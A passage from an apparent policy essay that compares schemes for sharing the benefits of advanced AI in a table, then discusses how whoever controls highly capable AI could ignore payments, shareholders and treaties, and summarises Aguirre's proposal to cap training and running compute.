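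| Basic income from taxes | Taxpayers, mainly owners | A law, perhaps tied to unemployment | Residents or citizens | The legislature | None |
| Universal basic compute | Not settled | Not settled | Possibly everyone | Whoever runs the computers | Use of AI, but no vote |
| Open-weight release | The developer | The developer's decision | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody, once people have copies | Full control of their own copy |
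| Open Global Investment | Investors | Buying shares | Shareholders worldwide | The host government | Votes, mostly for the wealthy |
| Joint international project | Member governments | A treaty | Members, perhaps others | The host, if it can seize the computers | Indirect, through governments |
| International benefit sharing | Leading countries or companies | Often a promise to follow safety rules | Poorer countries | The donor | None with money, more with chips and skills |

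If the controllers had AI that could do all the work and defeat any army, they would no longer need anyone's consent. They could stop every payment, cut off access to their models and ignore shareholders, courts and treaties. Open-weight models would be the hardest to take away, because people would already have copies, but the controllers could still confiscate the computers that run them. Off switches held by other countries would work only until the controllers built new data centres without them.

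No plan in the table would reliably survive that, but some could make it less likely. A joint project with working switches could prevent any one government from using the AI alone, if members set it up before the AI became strong enough to get round it. The members could still agree to neglect everyone else. Open weights might help outsiders keep some power to resist if defence is easier than attack, but could be disastrous if it isn't. Payments would not change who controls the AI.

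In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes avoiding the situation by not building such AI. Governments would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train or run a model, and developers would make tools that help people do their work instead of replacing them. Rulers would then still need workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. Governments could enforce the limits through the handful of companies that make the specialised chips, but all the major powers would have to accept the limits. Aguirre would leave any decision to go beyond the limits to humanity as a whole, but no institution exists for making such a decision.
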